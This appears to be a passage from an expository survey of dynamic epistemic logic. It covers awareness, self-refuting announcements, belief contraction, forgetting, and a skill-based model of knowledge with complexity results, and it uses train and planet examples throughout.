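The repair has two strange side effects. In the actual world, r was true before Alfred read the headline and is false afterwards, so his reading has changed the result of yesterday's match. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues allow this because they regard the value of any atom an agent is unaware of as a "don't care" value. Alfred also can't rule out the second world, in which he still hasn't heard of the rugby. Neither problem arises if the model contains both possible results from the start, as Dev's does, but the modeller then needs worlds for everything the agent might ever hear of.

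They also give a test for actions that change nobody's knowledge. Whichever action happens, the preconditions of all the actions an agent can't tell apart from it must together cover every case. The two-action model passes this test, but so does the single action that taught Alfred the rugby result, so the test is too weak.

The single action still helps explain implicit knowledge. Someone implicitly knows a sentence if she would know it explicitly after becoming aware, in this simple way, of all its atoms. On this reading, Newton implicitly knew the theory of relativity only if understanding its terms would have been enough for him to know it was true.

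Real people often don't accept a conclusion just by becoming aware of it. *Awareness of and awareness that* (Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada, 2020) keeps two records for each agent, one of the atoms she has in mind and one of the statements she has accepted as true. Becoming aware changes only the first record, while observing that something is true changes both. As with Lorini and Song's belief bases, she may have a conclusion in mind but not accept it until she infers it.

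### Statements that hearing makes false

Suppose Ann tells Ben, "The 9:15 is cancelled and you don't know it." This is true when she says it. In Ben's two-world model, p ∧ ¬K_b p is true at w, where the train is cancelled, and false at v, where it is running. Her announcement removes v. Ben then knows that the train is cancelled, so the second half of what she said is now false. *Characterizing Successful Formulas* (2012) has the same example with a butterfly on Bob's head. Fitch's argument already showed that Ben can't know such a sentence, even when he hears it from someone reliable.

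A formula is *successful* if announcing it when it is true always leaves it true, and *self-refuting* if doing so always makes it false. Some formulas are neither. *True Lies* (2016) gives the example of three muddy children, whose "no" stays true after the first round but becomes false after the second.

Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, proves that for one agent in S5, the unknowable formulas are exactly those that become false if one announces them often enough. With finitely many worlds, the reason is easy to see:

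1. Suppose φ is true and the agent can't know it. Then φ is false at some world she can't rule out, and announcing φ removes that world.
2. If φ is still true afterwards, the same applies again. The worlds would eventually run out, so at some point φ must become false.
3. Conversely, suppose she can know φ, and take a situation where she does. Then φ is true at every world she can't rule out. Announcing it removes none of these, so it stays true however often she hears it.

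The result assumes that people know whatever is true in all the remaining worlds. *Notes on neighborhood semantics for logics of unknown truths and false beliefs* (2020) drops this assumption, so "p, and you don't know it" can still be true after it is announced.

"You have never thought of the 9:15 being cancelled" also becomes false when Dev hears it, but this time because it brings the train to mind. The question "Have you ever thought of the 9:15?" would have done the same. The statement contains no information about whether the train is running and need not remove any worlds. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example "You are not aware of the fact that Valencia oranges mature in November!" They model this as an announcement followed by a change in awareness, and they insist on that order because if the listener became aware first, the sentence would already be false and nobody could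 truthfully announce it.

An announcement can also make a false statement true. "You are thinking about the 9:15" is false of Dev until someone says it to him. *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements* (2026) calls a formula a "true lie" if it becomes true after an announcement whenever it was false before.

### Correcting Carla

If Carla is sure that the train is running and Ann tells her that it is cancelled, the announcement removes v. Carla's *knowledge* arrows led from w to both worlds. Now only the arrow from w to itself remains, so she knows that the train is cancelled.

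The update fails when applied to the arrows for her *beliefs*. The only arrow from w leads to v, so removing v leaves no worlds that she considers possible. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the worlds she considers possible, so she believes both that the train is running and that it isn't. Even "The train is cancelled and you believe it is running" stays true after she hears it.

*Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the same problem with the example of Alice, who believes that she locked her office until Bob tells her that the door was open. The usual remedy is to rank worlds by plausibility. People believe what is true in the most plausible worlds, and Bob's remark changes Alice's ranking without deleting any worlds.

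But Bob may say only that the door *might* be open. Alice should then stop believing that she locked it, without coming to believe that she didn't. Belardinelli and Zhang argue that plausibility rankings can't represent this properly. In their own logic, if an agent believes something, hearing that it might be false adds worlds where it is false. Otherwise, hearing this changes nothing.

In the two-world model, telling Carla that the train might not be running restores a possibility she had excluded, which adds arrows to w from both worlds. She now has the same arrows as Ben, so she has gone from unrecognised to recognised ignorance without learning anything about the train. Dev reached the same state when his colleague asked him a question about the train that he had never considered.

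### Forgetting the answer and losing the question

A month later, Ann can't remember whether the 9:15 was cancelled that day. Van Ditmarsch, Herzig, Lang and Marquis modelled this kind of forgetting in *Introspective forgetting* (2009). Their agent forgets whether an atom is true and knows that she no longer knows it. Forgetting p adds a copy of each world that differs from it only in whether p is true, and makes the two indistinguishable to her. Ann's arrows become the same as Ben's, so KIp is true, and she keeps any knowledge that doesn't involve p. But KIp means only that she knows she is ignorant *now*. To know that she has forgotten, she must also remember that she once knew, and expressing that requires an operator for the past.

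Forgetting is harder to define for complex sentences. If Ann forgets whether "the train is cancelled and the bus is full" is true, she may have forgotten whether the train is cancelled, whether the bus is full, or both. *Forgetting complex propositions* (2015) extends the 2009 approach to such cases. It also distinguishes forgetting *whether* something is true from forgetting *that* it is true.

Losing the idea of the train is a different change. If p drops out of Ann's awareness set, she no longer knows p explicitly and doesn't know that she doesn't, like Dev at the start. Mentioning the 9:15 to her shows which kind of loss has occurred. If p has only left her awareness set, her information still rules out that the train was running, so she knows p explicitly again at once. If she has forgotten the answer, the mention only reminds her that she doesn't know. If she has lost both, she needs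 to hear the question and the answer.

Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada also define two operations. Forgetting deletes a statement from the record of what the agent has accepted and leaves what she has in mind unchanged. She may be able to infer the statement again from others she still accepts. Becoming unaware deletes atoms, which has wider effects. An agent who becomes unaware of "the train is cancelled and the bus is full" by losing both atoms can no longer think about either the train or the bus. They therefore define a weaker version, in which she may lose just one of the two.

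### Knowledge as a matter of skill

Liang and Wáng (2026), in *Epistemic Skills*, treat gaining knowledge as gaining skills and "descending into oblivion" as losing them. A skill can be anything that helps someone know things, including a profession or access to an archive. Each pair of worlds carries a label that lists the skills that *fail* to distinguish them. If C(a) is the set of a's skills and E(w, u) is the label on w and u, then

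K_a φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world u for which C(a) ⊆ E(w, u).

An agent can tell two worlds apart if she has at least one skill that isn't on the label for that pair. *Upskilling* adds skills to C(a), agent a's skill set, and *downskilling* removes them, while the worlds and labels stay the same. A proposition is *knowable* for an agent if she would know it after gaining some set of skills, and *forgettable* if she would not know it after losing some set.

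In their example, the worlds are the eight planets, and the skills are seeing a planet's size, its distance from the sun and whether it has a moon. Let p now be "it looks beautiful", which they stipulate to be true of Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Agent b can see a planet's size and whether it has a moon, and the planet in front of him is Earth.

| Planet | Size | Moon | Looks beautiful | Possible for b, with size and moon | Possible for b, with size only |
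|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | small | no | no | no | yes |
| Venus | small | no | no | no | yes |
| Earth | small | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mars | small | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Jupiter | large | yes | yes | no | no |
| Saturn | large | yes | yes | no | no |
| Uranus | medium | yes | no | no | no |
| Neptune | medium | yes | no | no | no |

With the size and moon skills, b can't tell Earth from Mars, but both look beautiful, so he knows p. Without the moon skill, he can't rule out Mercury or Venus either, and he no longer knows p. If he lost the size skill instead, he would also no longer know p, because he couldn't rule out Uranus and Neptune, which have moons and don't look beautiful. Agent a, who sees size and distance, starts out ignorant about whether p is true and would know p if she gained the moon skill.

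Liang and Wáng call b's new state oblivion, but he is in Ben's position, not Dev's. At each of the four small planets, b considers all four possible, and only two of them look beautiful. He is therefore ignorant whether p at all four, so he knows that he is ignorant. The same would be true if he lost every skill, because he would then consider all eight planets possible and know that he couldn't tell whether this one looks beautiful.

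Some of their other models allow unrecognised ignorance. Where the skills come from a table of attributes, indistinguishability is an equivalence relation, so S5 holds. In general, though, they require the relation only to be symmetric, so an agent may be ignorant without knowing it, or even "know" something false. K still depends only on which worlds are accessible, so by the theorem of Dekel and colleagues these models cannot represent unawareness.

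Tying knowledge to present skills also forces the modeller to count memory as a skill. Otherwise, if Ann reads the departures board and then loses her glasses, the model wrongly implies that she no longer knows that the train is cancelled.

Liang and Wáng consider 2,048 logics, a number set by how many operators are available. They ask how hard satisfiability and model checking are in these logics. Model checking means determining whether a formula is true at a given world of a given finite model.

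| What the logic can express | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of individuals and groups, without common knowledge | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| The same with common knowledge | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| The effect of particular skill changes | polynomial time | open |
| The effect of *some* or *every* possible skill change | PSPACE-complete | open |

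EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest of those that a program can solve in exponential time. A computer can quickly check whether b knows p after losing the moon skill. Checking formulas about what he could come to know or lose through arbitrary changes is harder. To prove this, Liang and Wáng translate a game into their logic. Two players take turns moving along the edges of a graph without reusing one, and whoever can't move loses. In the translation, choosing an edge corresponds to gaining a skill, and a formula is true exactly when the first player can force a win.
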